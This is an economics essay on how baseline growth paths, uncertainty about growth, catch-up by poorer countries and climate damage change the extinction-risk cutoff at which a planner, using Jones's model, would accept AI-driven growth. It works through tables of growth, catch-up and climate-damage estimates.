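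Economists who expected AI to have a small effect pointed to the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, and to an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Economists disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This makes it harder to remove AI's effect from the forecasts, because two economists who expect the same AI can expect very different growth from it.

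The sample is also small for such a prominent survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and fewer than 150 completed the questions, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for being well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the growth forecasts only modestly, but reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between economists who replied and similar ones who didn't.

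### Why the spread matters to a planner

A planner who compares AI with a range of growth rates, rather than a single rate, also considers futures in which people stay fairly poor. These futures weigh heavily when γ is above 1.

Suppose income per person will grow either 1 percent or 3 percent a year, with equal chances. The average is 2 percent and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, about what the long-run forecasts suggest. In 75 years, income will be either 2.1 or 9.2 times today's. The average of those is 5.6, so uncertainty about growth makes average future income higher than the 4.4 times today's that certain growth of 2 percent would produce.

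A planner with γ = 2 would instead prefer steady growth of 2 percent to the gamble, even though the gamble has a higher average income. In Jones's model, welfare falls short of its ceiling by 1 divided by consumption, which is 0.47 in the poorer future and 0.11 in the richer one. The average shortfall is 0.29, the same as from a certain income of 3.4 times today's, which is less than steady growth would provide.

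The same thing happens when the planner adds up all years. With R at 2 percent, total welfare is 316.7 at 1 percent growth and 330 at 3 percent. The average is 323.3, against 325 for certain growth of 2 percent. A certain rate of 1.75 percent also gives 323.3, so uncertainty has the same effect as lowering the baseline by a quarter of a point. The risk cutoff rises from 4.9 to 5.4 percent if AI growth is 10 percent in either case. The equivalent certain rate is about 1.67 percent at γ = 3 and stays at 2 percent with log utility, where every point of growth is worth the same.

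A planner with γ = 2 who faced a 5 percent extinction risk would refuse AI if sure of 2 percent growth, but would accept it under the gamble. If growth then turned out to be 3 percent, refusing would have been better. Waiting to learn which growth rate will occur might help, but it could take a very long time, since Müller's 118 years of data provide little information about changes in the underlying rate.

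The effect grows quickly with the spread. If growth were equally likely to be zero or 4 percent, the average would still be 2 percent, but the equivalent certain rate would be only 1 percent. Uncertainty about the average rate over many decades lowers the planner's welfare much more than ordinary booms and recessions do. An economy that alternated between years of 1 and 3 percent growth would end up almost exactly where steady 2 percent growth would take it.

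Very bad futures disproportionately affect the equivalent certain growth rate, even when they are unlikely. If growth would otherwise be a certain 2 percent a year, a 1 percent chance that income instead shrinks by 1 percent a year forever lowers the equivalent certain rate to 1.88 percent at γ = 2. A 1 percent chance of growing 5 percent a year forever would raise it only to 2.02 percent.

Rennert and colleagues removed the most extreme futures from the statistical model's simulations, including those with average growth below about −1 percent or above about 5 percent through 2300. They had good reason to, since no country in their historical data has shrunk by more than 1 percent a year for a century. But for a planner with γ above 1, removing the low-growth futures raises expected welfare more than removing the high-growth futures lowers it, so the world without AI looks slightly better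 than the full model implies.

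## How much does catch-up by poorer countries add?

Forecasts of income growth are usually higher for the whole world than for the frontier, because poorer countries grow faster as they catch up. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points a year in Müller's model, but larger in the OECD's scenarios.

Poorer countries have two growth advantages. Another machine adds more to output where workers have little equipment than where they have plenty, and copying a known method is usually cheaper than inventing a new one. Both advantages fade as a country gets richer, so catch-up raises its income level but not its long-run growth rate. A country with a quarter of the frontier's income can gain a factor of four from catching up. Spread evenly over a century, that gain would add 1.4 percentage points a year to its growth until it caught up.

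### The OECD's rule

In the OECD's model, catch-up adds to the growth of a country's labour efficiency by

extra growth = speed × ln(frontier efficiency / own efficiency)

where the frontier is the United States. Guillemette estimates that a country with average institutions has a speed of about 1.3 percent, meaning that it closes 1.3 percent of its remaining gap each year. (A note to one of the paper's charts gives 1 percent instead, which would make catching up take about a third longer.)

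A country at a quarter of frontier efficiency has a logarithmic gap of 1.39, so catch-up at first adds 1.8 percentage points to its annual growth. Half of that gap closes in about 53 years, which brings the country to half the frontier level, where catch-up adds only 0.9 points. After another 53 years, it reaches 71 percent of the frontier level.

The speed of catch-up ranges from zero to 2.6 percent a year, depending on the rule of law, economic openness and a record of low, stable inflation. The table shows how different speeds would affect a country that starts at a quarter of frontier efficiency.

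| Speed, percent a year | Extra growth at first, percentage points | Years to close half the logarithmic gap | Efficiency after 75 years (frontier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 1.0 | 99 | 44 |
| 1.3 (average institutions) | 1.8 | 53 | 59 |
| 2.0 (advanced G20 economies) | 2.8 | 35 | 73 |

The countries furthest behind tend to catch up slowest. Emerging G20 economies close the gap at an average speed of 1.1 percent, not much faster than sub-Saharan Africa. Catch-up adds less to growth in sub-Saharan Africa than in South Asia, even though Africa is further behind. Until 2050, negative momentum from sub-Saharan Africa's weak recent performance cancels almost all of its gain from catch-up. As that momentum fades, the region's growth improves without any change in policy.

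Catch-up adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of global labour efficiency up to 2050. Even so, incomes remain far apart in 2100. The median OECD country rises from 66 percent of the American standard of living in 2025 to 86 percent. Latin America, South Asia and East Asia each get 10 to 20 percentage points closer to the American level, while sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East make less progress. Guillemette assumes that each country's institutions will stay as they are today, so reforms could make catch-up faster.

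A world average also hides much of what happens to poor people. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about 3 percent of world output, so doubling every income there would raise average world income by only that much. Population growth can lower the average while nobody gets poorer. Suppose half the world's people earn 60 and half earn 10. If the poorer group grows to 60 percent of the population, average income falls from 35 to 30 although no one's income has changed.

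### Have poorer countries been catching up?

For most of modern history, poorer countries fell further behind richer ones. The ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries increased fivefold from 1870 to 1990. In the 1990s, economists who tested for catch-up found it only among countries with similar schooling, policies and institutions.

By the mid-2000s, poorer countries were catching up on average. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compares countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years. From 1985 to 1995, richer countries grew faster, and the income gap widened by 0.5 percent a year. From 2005 to 2015, it narrowed by 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the frontier's income grows about 1 percentage point faster than the frontier.

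Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian's *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021) also found that poorer countries had been catching up since the mid-1990s, but so slowly that the average one would need about 170 years to close half the gap. Its averages by decade show that the change was abrupt.

| Countries | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
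| Middle-income | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| High-income | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

*Growth of income per person, percent a year. The countries in each group change from decade to decade.*

Much of the improvement came from fewer countries getting poorer. Income per person shrank in 42 percent of low-income countries in the 1980s, but in only 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. By the 2010s, low-income countries' growth lead over rich ones had fallen from 1.5 percentage points to 0.65.

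These speeds are well below the OECD's 1.3 percent, but the two are compatible because the OECD's figure describes a country with average institutions, and many poor countries have worse ones. The studies also count every country equally. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so their success affects an average over people far more than an average over countries. India's income per person was about one-thirtieth of America's in 1990 and one-ninth in 2017.

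It is less clear why the pattern changed. Kremer and colleagues found that policies and institutions had also become more alike, with 17 of the 20 measures they could compare over time converging. Those measures also became worse at predicting growth. In 1985, a country with much better political rights than average (one standard deviation) tended to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005 the advantage had almost vanished. Kremer and colleagues consider two explanations. Only terrible institutions may hold a country back, and fewer countries have them now, or the earlier correlations may have been partly flukes. They warn against projecting the recent trend forward.

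### Catching up with whom?

Critics argue that this work mixes up two kinds of convergence, one in which a country returns to its own normal path after a shock and one in which that path moves closer to the frontier.

In *Comment*, Acemoglu and Molina (2022) reanalysed the same data and allowed each country its own long-run level of income. They found that more than 88 percent of countries were converging to their own levels, with no major change over the decades. In their view, the apparent shift towards catch-up comes from a statistical bias that varies over time. Kremer and his co-authors reply that fixing each country's long-run level removes what they want to study. When they let those levels change from decade to decade, they found that the levels had moved closer together since 1990.

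Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, also let long-run growth rates differ between countries, since some countries are better placed to benefit from new technology. Using data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they estimate that a typical country closes about 11 percent of the distance to its own long-run path each year. That is roughly how fast economies recover from recessions, and it does not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The older method gives a convergence rate across countries of only 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year, which they regard as little evidence of catch-up.

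Their 11 percent would be the wrong number to use in a world baseline, because returning to a path that stays far below American incomes doesn't bring a poor country closer to them. But their results cast doubt on the OECD's assumption that every country is heading for the same frontier. If countries can have permanently different growth rates, some income gaps may never close.

Fiaschi and Johnson (2025), in *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita*, studied the distribution of output per worker across 102 countries. From 1970 to 1995, countries were separating into a rich group and a poor group. From 2000 to 2010 they seemed to be converging towards a single group, but some evidence suggests that the two-group pattern returned after 2010. The gap between top and bottom narrowed in the 2000s mainly because the richest fifth of countries fell back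 towards the average, while the bottom 60 percent hardly moved up.

### The stall since 2019

More recent data favour the sceptics. The World Bank (2026) projects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. According to the World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook*, around half of all developing economies have not narrowed the gap since 2019.

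Income per person in developing economies is about 12 percent of the advanced-economy level, BusinessDay's *Says global growth to remain steady over next two years* reports from the Bank's January forecast. The forecast was for that income to grow 3 percent in 2026, about a percentage point below the 2000–2019 average. The Bank has since cut its forecast for total output because of the war in the Middle East. These comparisons use market exchange rates, which make poor countries look poorer than the OECD's price-adjusted figures do.

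The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) attributes the recent weakness in catch-up to a series of shocks since 2019, including the current energy crisis. Catch-up could resume when these shocks pass. But poorer countries have gained on richer ones for only about 25 of the past 150 years, and those years included China's boom and cheap finance. It seems safer to treat the OECD's 0.6 points as a reasonable central guess for the world up to 2050 than to assume that the speed of the 2000s will return. The actual figure seems more likely to be lower than 0.6 than higher.

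Complete catch-up this century would require a much larger change in growth rates. *Prosperity Within Limits?* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which every country reaches an income of €60,000 per person by 2100. Incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and in South and Southeast Asia would have to grow 3 to 4 percent a year, about as fast as East Asia has grown over the past 75 years. Incomes in the richest regions would grow 0 to 0.5 percent a year. The paper presents this scenario as a target for climate policy, not as a forecast.

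### Why poorer people would accept more risk

Jones uses American data to set both the starting level of consumption and the value of a year of life. A planner for the whole world has to consider much poorer people, for whom extra consumption is worth more relative to extra years of life.

In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is that person's consumption relative to the American average. A year of life is therefore worth 6 years of consumption at the American average, 2.5 at half that level, and 0.75 at a quarter. With log utility, the value falls much less, to 4.6 at a quarter of the American average.

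The difference can reverse the decision in Jones's simple model. With 10 percent AI growth and a 2 percent yearly extinction risk, the planner stops the AI once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. For Americans it is already worth more than that, so a planner for them would never start the AI. At γ = 2, a planner for people with half of American consumption would run it for more than five years, at a total extinction risk of about 10 percent.

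This willingness to gamble follows from the shape of the utility function, not from a survey of poor people. At γ = 2, the formula also gives implausible results at low incomes. A year of life has no value at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and a negative value below that. A planner who took this literally would count the lives of a large share of humanity as worse than death. Even at a quarter of American consumption the value looks too low, since a person would presumably give up a year's consumption to be alive for that year. Jones notes this objection, which goes back to the economist Sherwin Rosen.

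A lower γ avoids most of the problem. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for Britain. With that value, a year of life at a quarter of American consumption is worth about three years' consumption.

### What an American baseline gets wrong

The next table shows the risk cutoff for people at different incomes, calculated with Jones's method. The assumptions are that AI raises frontier growth to 10 percent a year, that R is 2 percent for everyone, and that poorer countries catch up at the OECD's average speed of 1.3 percent, with or without AI.

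| People | Growth without AI | Cutoff, log utility | Cutoff, γ = 1.25 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2 percent | 36.4 percent | 17.3 percent | 4.9 percent |
| A quarter of American consumption, no catch-up | 2 percent | 41.6 percent | 26.9 percent | 21.1 percent |
| A quarter of American consumption, with catch-up | 3.8 percent, fading to 2 | 39.4 percent | 22.2 percent | 13.8 percent |
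| Mixed world: one-fifth Americans, the rest at a quarter with catch-up | Mixed | 38.7 percent | 21.2 percent | 11.9 percent |

A model built on American data makes two errors when applied to the whole world. It leaves out catch-up, so it underestimates how rich the world would be in later decades without AI, and therefore overstates the loss from refusing AI. It also treats everyone as if they already consumed as much as an American, which understates how much they would gain from faster growth and so understates the loss. The second error is larger in every column, so on balance the model understates what the world as a whole would lose by refusing AI.

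The difference between the American cutoff and the mixed world's depends on γ. With log utility, the mixed world's cutoff is barely higher. At γ = 2 it is more than twice as high, but at that value the formula undervalues poor people's lives, so the middle column is probably the best guide. At γ = 1.25, going from Americans to the mixed world raises the cutoff from 17.3 to 21.2 percent, more than lowering the American growth rate from 2 to 1.5 percent would.

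If the stall since 2019 continued, poorer people's cutoffs would move towards the figures without catch-up. The figures also assume that poor people get their share of national growth. *Growing Pains?*, a reply to Kremer's paper, points out that inequality within countries rose while countries were converging, so the poor gained less than the national average. This is another reason to think that a baseline using national averages overstates how well the poor would do without AI.

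All of this assumes that AI speeds up growth everywhere. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, has warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Fortune 2026). The languages of about half the world's people are still poorly represented in leading models' training data. Suppose AI raised growth to 10 percent for Americans in the mixed world but left everyone else on their old path, while everyone still faced the risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the cutoff would drop from 11.9 percent to about 1.2 percent. Poorer people's greater tolerance for risk is an argument for using AI only if they receive the growth.

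## How much does climate change subtract?

Most poor countries are hot, and further warming may slow their catch-up growth. It may also slow growth at the frontier. Estimates of the damage in 2100 range from 1 or 2 percent of world output to more than half. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about whether a hotter climate reduces an economy's output once or permanently slows its growth.

### A one-off loss or slower growth

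Suppose a country's income per person would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, and a permanent rise in temperature reduces its output by 1 percent in the first year.

If heat spoils the same share of the harvest and tires workers by the same amount every year, it has only a level effect, which lowers income without changing its growth rate. If it discourages investment and research, so that income grows a percentage point less every year, it has a growth effect. In a middle case, growth slows for some years and then recovers.

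| After the first year | Income in 2100 (today = 1) | Loss compared with no warming |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays 1 percent lower | 4.4 | 1 percent |
| The loss of growth shrinks by 8 percent a year | 3.9 | 12 percent |
| Growth stays 1 percentage point lower | 2.1 | 52 percent |

### Comparing each country with itself

Hot countries are poorer than cold ones, by about 8.5 percent of national income for each degree Celsius. But they differ in their institutions and history too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of heat. *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012) therefore compares hot and cool years within the same country, using data on 125 countries from 1950 to 2003. Its method, which most later studies share in some form, has four steps.

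1. Measure how much hotter or cooler than usual each country was in each year.
2. Remove whatever affected a whole region, or poor countries in general, in that year.
3. Check whether growth was lower in the hotter years.
4. Add the temperatures of earlier years, to see whether growth rebounds.

The last step separates level effects from growth effects. If a hot year ruins a harvest, growth drops that year and jumps the next, when the harvest returns to normal, so the two changes add up to zero. If a hot year delays the adoption of new technology, growth drops without a later rebound, and the sum stays negative.

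Dell and colleagues found that in poor countries, a year 1°C hotter than usual lowered growth by about 1.3 percentage points. When they added the previous year's temperature, they found a drop of 1.6 points in the hot year and a rebound of 0.5 the next year, so about two-thirds of the loss remained. When they included ten earlier years, the remaining loss was still around 1 point, but in one version they could not distinguish it from zero. They found no reliable effect in rich countries. Hot years in poor countries also reduced industrial output and made irregular changes of leader more common, and both could plausibly slow growth for longer than a bad harvest does.

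Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 and let the effect of heat depend on how hot a country already is. Growth was highest at an average temperature of about 13°C, so warming would raise growth in cold countries and lower it in hot ones. If these changes in growth are permanent, unchecked warming would leave average world income about 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would be without warming.

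### The same data, fitted 800 ways

Economic theory doesn't specify the equation that links temperature to output, so researchers choose one. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, tried 800 versions on the data that Burke and his co-authors had used. The versions differed in the shape of the temperature curve, in how they treated rainfall and long-run trends, and in whether temperature affected the level of output or its growth. They fitted each version to part of the data and tested how well it predicted the rest.

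Among the versions that predicted best, those with growth effects gave a 95 percent range for the effect on world GDP in 2100 from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain. Those with level effects gave a range from an 8.5 percent loss to a 1.8 percent gain. The version that Burke and his co-authors preferred was not among the best predictors. It gives each country its own curved growth trend, and removing those trends turns the projected loss into a gain.

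This test can't settle the dispute, because the list also includes some growth models. Temperature explains very little of the year-to-year variation in growth, so even versions that left it out predicted about as well as the best ones, and the test could easily miss a small but lasting effect on growth. The rebounds are better evidence. When Newell and colleagues included earlier years' temperatures, most of the initial effect on growth reversed, as expected if heat lowers output only while the heat lasts.

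### Losses that build up and then stop

Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, propose an alternative to the two extremes. They start from the fact that countries borrow technology from one another. If heat permanently lowered a country's growth rate, hot countries should have fallen further and further behind. But each extra degree of average temperature is associated with 8.2 percent lower income in 2019 and only 0.025 percentage points slower annual growth since 1970, a difference in growth that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

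Borrowed technology takes time to arrive, though, so a setback can last for years. In their model, a country draws about 8 percent of its technology each year from the frontier and the rest from its own past. The middle row of the table above uses the 8 percent figure. A permanent 1 percent setback to technology adoption grows over several decades into a loss of about 12 percent, then stops growing.

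Nath and colleagues also account for the tendency of hot years to follow one another. In a hot country, about 40 percent of an unexpected rise in temperature remains the next year, and about 20 percent after five years. An estimate that ignored this would attribute the damage from several hot years to just one. They therefore divide the total output lost over ten years by the total extra heat over the same period. For example, if temperature is 1°C above normal in the first year, 0.4°C in the second and 0.2°C in each of the next eight, the extra heat adds up to 3 degree-years. If output is 1 percent lower throughout, the total loss is 10 percent of a year's output, so a permanent rise of 1°C would lower output by about 3.3 percent.

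They applied their estimates to a high-emission scenario with about 3.7°C of global warming by 2099.

| Region | Level effect only | Effects that fade | Permanent growth effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −2 | −12 | −27 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −5 | −21 | −86 |
| Asia | −4 | −18 | −73 |
| North America | −1 | −10 | −20 |
| Europe | 0 | +1 | +97 |

*Change in income in 2099 because of warming, percent.*

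The right-hand column uses the estimates from Burke's paper, which imply that warming alone would nearly double European incomes and cut African ones by 86 percent. That is hard to believe, and the middle column seems the most credible of the three. Its estimates are still uncertain, because using different controls lowers the estimated world loss to 7 percent, while projecting directly from the technology model raises it to 20 percent.

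The North American figure is more useful than the world average for modeling the frontier. It is a loss of 5 to 10 percent by 2099, depending on the controls, or roughly 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The paper also calculates that warming could slow technical progress at the frontier by 0.04 to 0.09 points a year, but it has no direct evidence that heat slows innovation.

### The temperature of the whole planet

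Bilal and Känzig give a far higher estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026). They argue that comparing countries with one another misses most of the damage. Researchers who use that method usually remove anything that affected all countries in the same year, so that a world recession doesn't distort the results, but this also removes the effect of a year in which the whole planet was hot.

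Bilal and Känzig instead compared world output with the planet's average temperature, including the oceans. They used natural fluctuations, such as those from volcanoes and El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. In data on 173 countries since 1960, an unexpected rise of 1°C was associated with a fall in world income per person that reached 14 percent after six years. In older data on 43 countries since 1860, the fall reached 18 percent. After accounting for how long the warming lasted, they estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by 22 to 34 percent.

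When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, a permanent 1°C rise cost only about 3 percent, close to earlier results. They think global temperature matters more because droughts, storms and extreme rain depend on the oceans and the atmosphere as a whole. A hot year for the planet brings many more of these disasters than a hot year in one country. They calculate that extreme weather accounts for about half of the effect.

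They project that if the planet warms to 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, world income per person will be 53 percent lower than without further warming, with a 95 percent range of 29 to 77 percent. They assume that a given amount of warming lowers the level of income, not its long-run growth rate. But as long as the planet keeps warming, each year adds a new loss, which looks much like slower growth. A 53 percent loss by 2100 lowers annual growth by about 1 percentage point.

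This estimate is uncertain, partly because the world has only one average temperature a year, which gives Bilal and Känzig far fewer independent observations than researchers who compare countries. The natural fluctuations they study are also much smaller than 1°C, so they have to assume that larger and more gradual changes do proportionate damage. The most obvious problem is that hot years might have coincided with recessions or oil shocks, but their results hardly changed when they controlled for these, left out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, or used shorter periods.

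Their account of the past is harder to accept. They calculate that by 2019 warming was cutting world growth by a third, and that income per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Nath and his co-authors estimate that roughly the same warming reduced world output by 0.4 to 0.8 percent. American productivity growth has returned to about its post-war average during some of the hottest years on record. A one-third cut in growth ought to be easier to see, although something else could have offset the damage.

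*Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) falls between the extremes. It finds that growth slows only while temperatures keep rising. An increase of 0.01°C a year above historical norms lowers annual growth in world income per person by 0.05 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, warming of 1.5°C over 75 years would lower annual growth by about 0.1 points. Unlike Nath and his co-authors, Centorrino and colleagues find losses in cold and rich countries too.

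### A prominent estimate that its authors withdrew

In December 2025 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research retracted their April 2024 *Nature* paper, which had estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19 percent within 26 years. News reports put the cost at $38 trillion a year. The paper's estimated loss by 2100 was 62 percent, about three times as much as in similar earlier work, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

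Critics had found two problems, which the Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) describes. The data for Uzbekistan used the wrong exchange rate for 1995 to 1999, which created a large false jump in income in 2000. Uzbekistan had a disproportionate influence on the global estimate, and without it the estimate was close to earlier ones. The Nature study also treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were, which made the estimate look more precise than it was.

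The authors corrected the data, added controls and estimated a loss of 17 percent by mid-century, with a likely range of 6 to 31 percent instead of 11 to 29. *Nature* decided that these changes were too extensive for a correction. The institute announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the authors would submit a new version for review. Christof Schötz, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between regions that are far apart but economically linked.

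Even the revised figure would take about 0.7 percentage points a year off growth until mid-century, so it would dominate any baseline that included it. It can enter a baseline indirectly, through the climate scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts that the network had just updated those scenarios using the paper. Modellers who borrow income projections from them should check which edition they are using.

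### The OECD's two damage curves

The OECD's long-run scenarios make it easy to convert these estimates into a growth rate, because they apply a middling estimate and a very high one to the same economy. In both, countries keep replacing fossil fuels at their recent pace, and the planet is 2.5°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation.

On the median curve, which summarises many earlier studies, the percentage of output lost is roughly the square of the warming in degrees, so 2°C of warming reduces output by 4 percent and 3°C by 9 percent. Guillemette projects a loss of nearly 9 percent by 2100, more than the 6 percent or so that the formula gives for 2.5°C, because the countries that lose the most output produce a growing share of the world total. The steep curve follows the 2024 draft of Bilal and Känzig's paper and gives a loss of 36 percent. The published version implies even more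 damage.

Spread over 75 years, a 9 percent loss lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and a 36 percent loss lowers it by about 0.6. The second figure is slightly too high for a forecast that starts from today's income, because past warming has already lowered output by 1¾ percent on the median curve and 8 percent on the steep one. Future losses alone lower growth by about 0.1 and 0.5 points a year.

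Subtracting a constant amount from growth is a reasonable approximation until 2100. On the median curve the loss reaches 4 percent in 2050, so growth is about 0.1 percentage points lower both before and after that date. The deduction should end when the planet stops warming, because both curves describe effects on the level of output, and continuing it would treat them as effects on growth.

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss of world output or income by about 2100 | Deduction from growth, percentage points a year |
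|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, median curve | 2.5°C | 9 percent | 0.1 |
| OECD, steep curve | 2.5°C | 36 percent | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Nath and colleagues | High emissions | 8 to 13 percent | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Burke and colleagues | High emissions | 23 percent | 0.3 |
| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53 percent | 1.0 |

The steady path and the slowdown path differ by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year until 2100. Climate damage would close only about a sixth of that gap under the median damage curve, but most of it under the steep curve.

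| Income in 2100 (today = 1) | No further damage | Median curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Slowdown path | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

On the median curve, climate damage changes baseline growth less than the OECD's choice of 1 percent instead of 1.5 percent for technical progress. In Jones's model with γ = 2, lowering baseline growth from 2 to 1.9 percent raises the risk cutoff only from 4.9 to 5.1 percent, while lowering it to 1.5 percent raises the cutoff to 5.9 percent.

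A modeller can't avoid the deduction by assuming that countries cut their emissions, because the cuts also cost money. In the OECD's transition scenarios, countries hold warming to 1.6°C. On the median curve, world output then overtakes the business-as-usual level only around 2085 if the cost of cutting emissions falls quickly, and not before 2100 if it falls slowly. On the steep curve, it does so by the 2040s or 2050s.

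### Baselines that already include the damage

The slowdown path comes from the OECD's median-damage scenario, so its 1.25 percent growth rate already accounts for climate damage. Subtracting another 0.1 percentage points would count the same losses twice and lower income in 2100 from 2.8 to 2.6 times today's level. To switch to the steep curve, a modeller has to add back the median losses before subtracting the steep curve's losses, which leaves income in 2100 at 2.1 times today's level.

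The steady path has no explicit climate damage, but it extends a growth record that already includes some damage from past warming. On the median curve this hardly matters, because all the warming so far has reduced output by less than 2 percent. On the steep curve, warming has lowered growth by roughly 0.1 points a year since the 1960s. Extending the trend assumes that this drag will continue, so the right deduction is about 0.4 points instead of 0.5.

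Nath and colleagues treat the income pathways used by climate researchers as describing a world without climate change, so all future climate damage has to be subtracted from them. The expert forecasts that Rennert's group collected may already include some of that damage.

### What the estimates leave out

All of these projections extrapolate far beyond past experience. In the scenario that Nath and his co-authors use, about 35 percent of today's world population live in countries that will become hotter than any country in the historical data. People may adapt, for instance by changing crops or moving indoors, but the OECD doesn't account for this or for migration between countries.

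The OECD's curves are smooth and leave out tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly, as when an ice sheet collapses. Nath and his co-authors also leave out tipping points, along with hurricanes and coastal flooding. Most of the omissions make the estimated losses too low, though leaving out adaptation makes them too high.

Deaths are probably the most important omission for a planner weighing income against survival. A death doesn't lower GDP per person and can even raise it. But Jones values a life at about $10 million, or 250 years of an average American's consumption. If warming killed one more American in every 10,000 each year, the loss at that value would equal 2.5 percent of the country's consumption, more than a quarter of the OECD's median estimate for 2100. The loss would be smaller if the victims were mostly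 old, but almost none of it would appear in a projection of income per person.

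## How far does each growth path change the verdict on AI?

By 2100, incomes on the steady, slowdown and levelling-off paths are 4.4, 2.8 and 1.6 times today's. A planner deciding whether to use AI cares about the welfare those incomes provide, which differs much less. Replacing constant 2 percent growth with each path in Jones's richer model shows the effect on the risk cutoff. As before, γ is 2, R is 2 percent, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption.

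### Cutoffs for the three paths

At γ = 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so its ceiling is 7. Total welfare without AI is therefore 350 minus the integral of e^(−0.02t)/c(t) over all future time.

- On the steady path, the total shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25.
- On the slowdown path, consumption is e^(0.02t − 0.00015t²) until 2050, and those 25 years contribute 16.2. By then consumption is 1.501 times today's and a year of welfare has a weight of 0.607. Growth of 1.25 percent continues from there, so the later years contribute 0.607/1.501/0.0325, or 12.4.
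- On the levelling-off path, consumption is (7 − 6e^(−0.01t))^(1/3), from Jones's equation for a shrinking population, and the integral comes to 36.5.
- With no growth at all, the total is 1/0.02, or 50.

With AI, the shortfall is only 8.3, which leaves welfare of 341.7. The cutoff is again one minus the ratio of the two welfare totals.

| Path without AI | Welfare without AI | Cutoff, percent | Constant growth with the same cutoff, percent a year |
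|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 325.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Slowdown | 321.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Levelling-off | 313.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| No growth | 300.0 | 12.2 | 0 |

Only the steady path's cutoff is Jones's own. The others are new calculations with the same equations.

The choice among the three paths changes the decision only if the planner puts the risk of extinction between 4.9 and 8.3 percent. At 3 percent the planner would use AI on all three paths, and at 10 percent on none of them.

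The levelling-off path has a high cutoff mainly because its growth fades quickly. In the older growth theory, the same shrinking population lets income rise 7.4-fold before growth ends, and the cutoff is only 5.9 percent. This is the same cutoff as for the slowdown path, on which growth never stops. More than half of the levelling-off path's extra shortfall compared with the steady path arises before 2100.

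A more patient planner gives more weight to later centuries. With R at 1 percent, the cutoff is 3.5 percent on the steady path, 4.6 percent on the slowdown path and 8.3 percent on the levelling-off path, so the highest is 2.4 times the lowest, up from 1.7 times.

The value of γ also affects how far apart the paths are.

| Path without AI | Log utility | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
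| Steady | 36.4 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Slowdown | 39.0 | 19.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Levelling-off | 42.5 | 23.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| No growth | 45.5 | 27.0 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

*Risk cutoff, percent.*

Moving from the steady to the levelling-off path raises the cutoff by about a sixth with log utility, but almost doubles it at γ = 3.

### A ten-year delay

If the planner waits ten years before using AI, income then grows at 10 percent from whatever level it has reached. On the steady path, the shortfall is 8.2 during the wait and 5.6 afterwards, or 13.8 in total, compared with 8.3 if AI starts now. The delay therefore lowers welfare by 5.5 units, or 1.6 percent of the 341.7 that AI would provide today.

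| Path during the delay | Income after ten years (today = 1) | Cost of the delay, percent of welfare with AI | Risk at launch that would justify waiting, if today's risk is 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.22 | 1.6 | 2.9 percent |
| Slowdown | 1.20 | 1.6 | 2.9 percent |
| Levelling-off | 1.16 | 1.7 | 2.8 percent |
| No growth | 1.00 | 2.2 | 2.2 percent |

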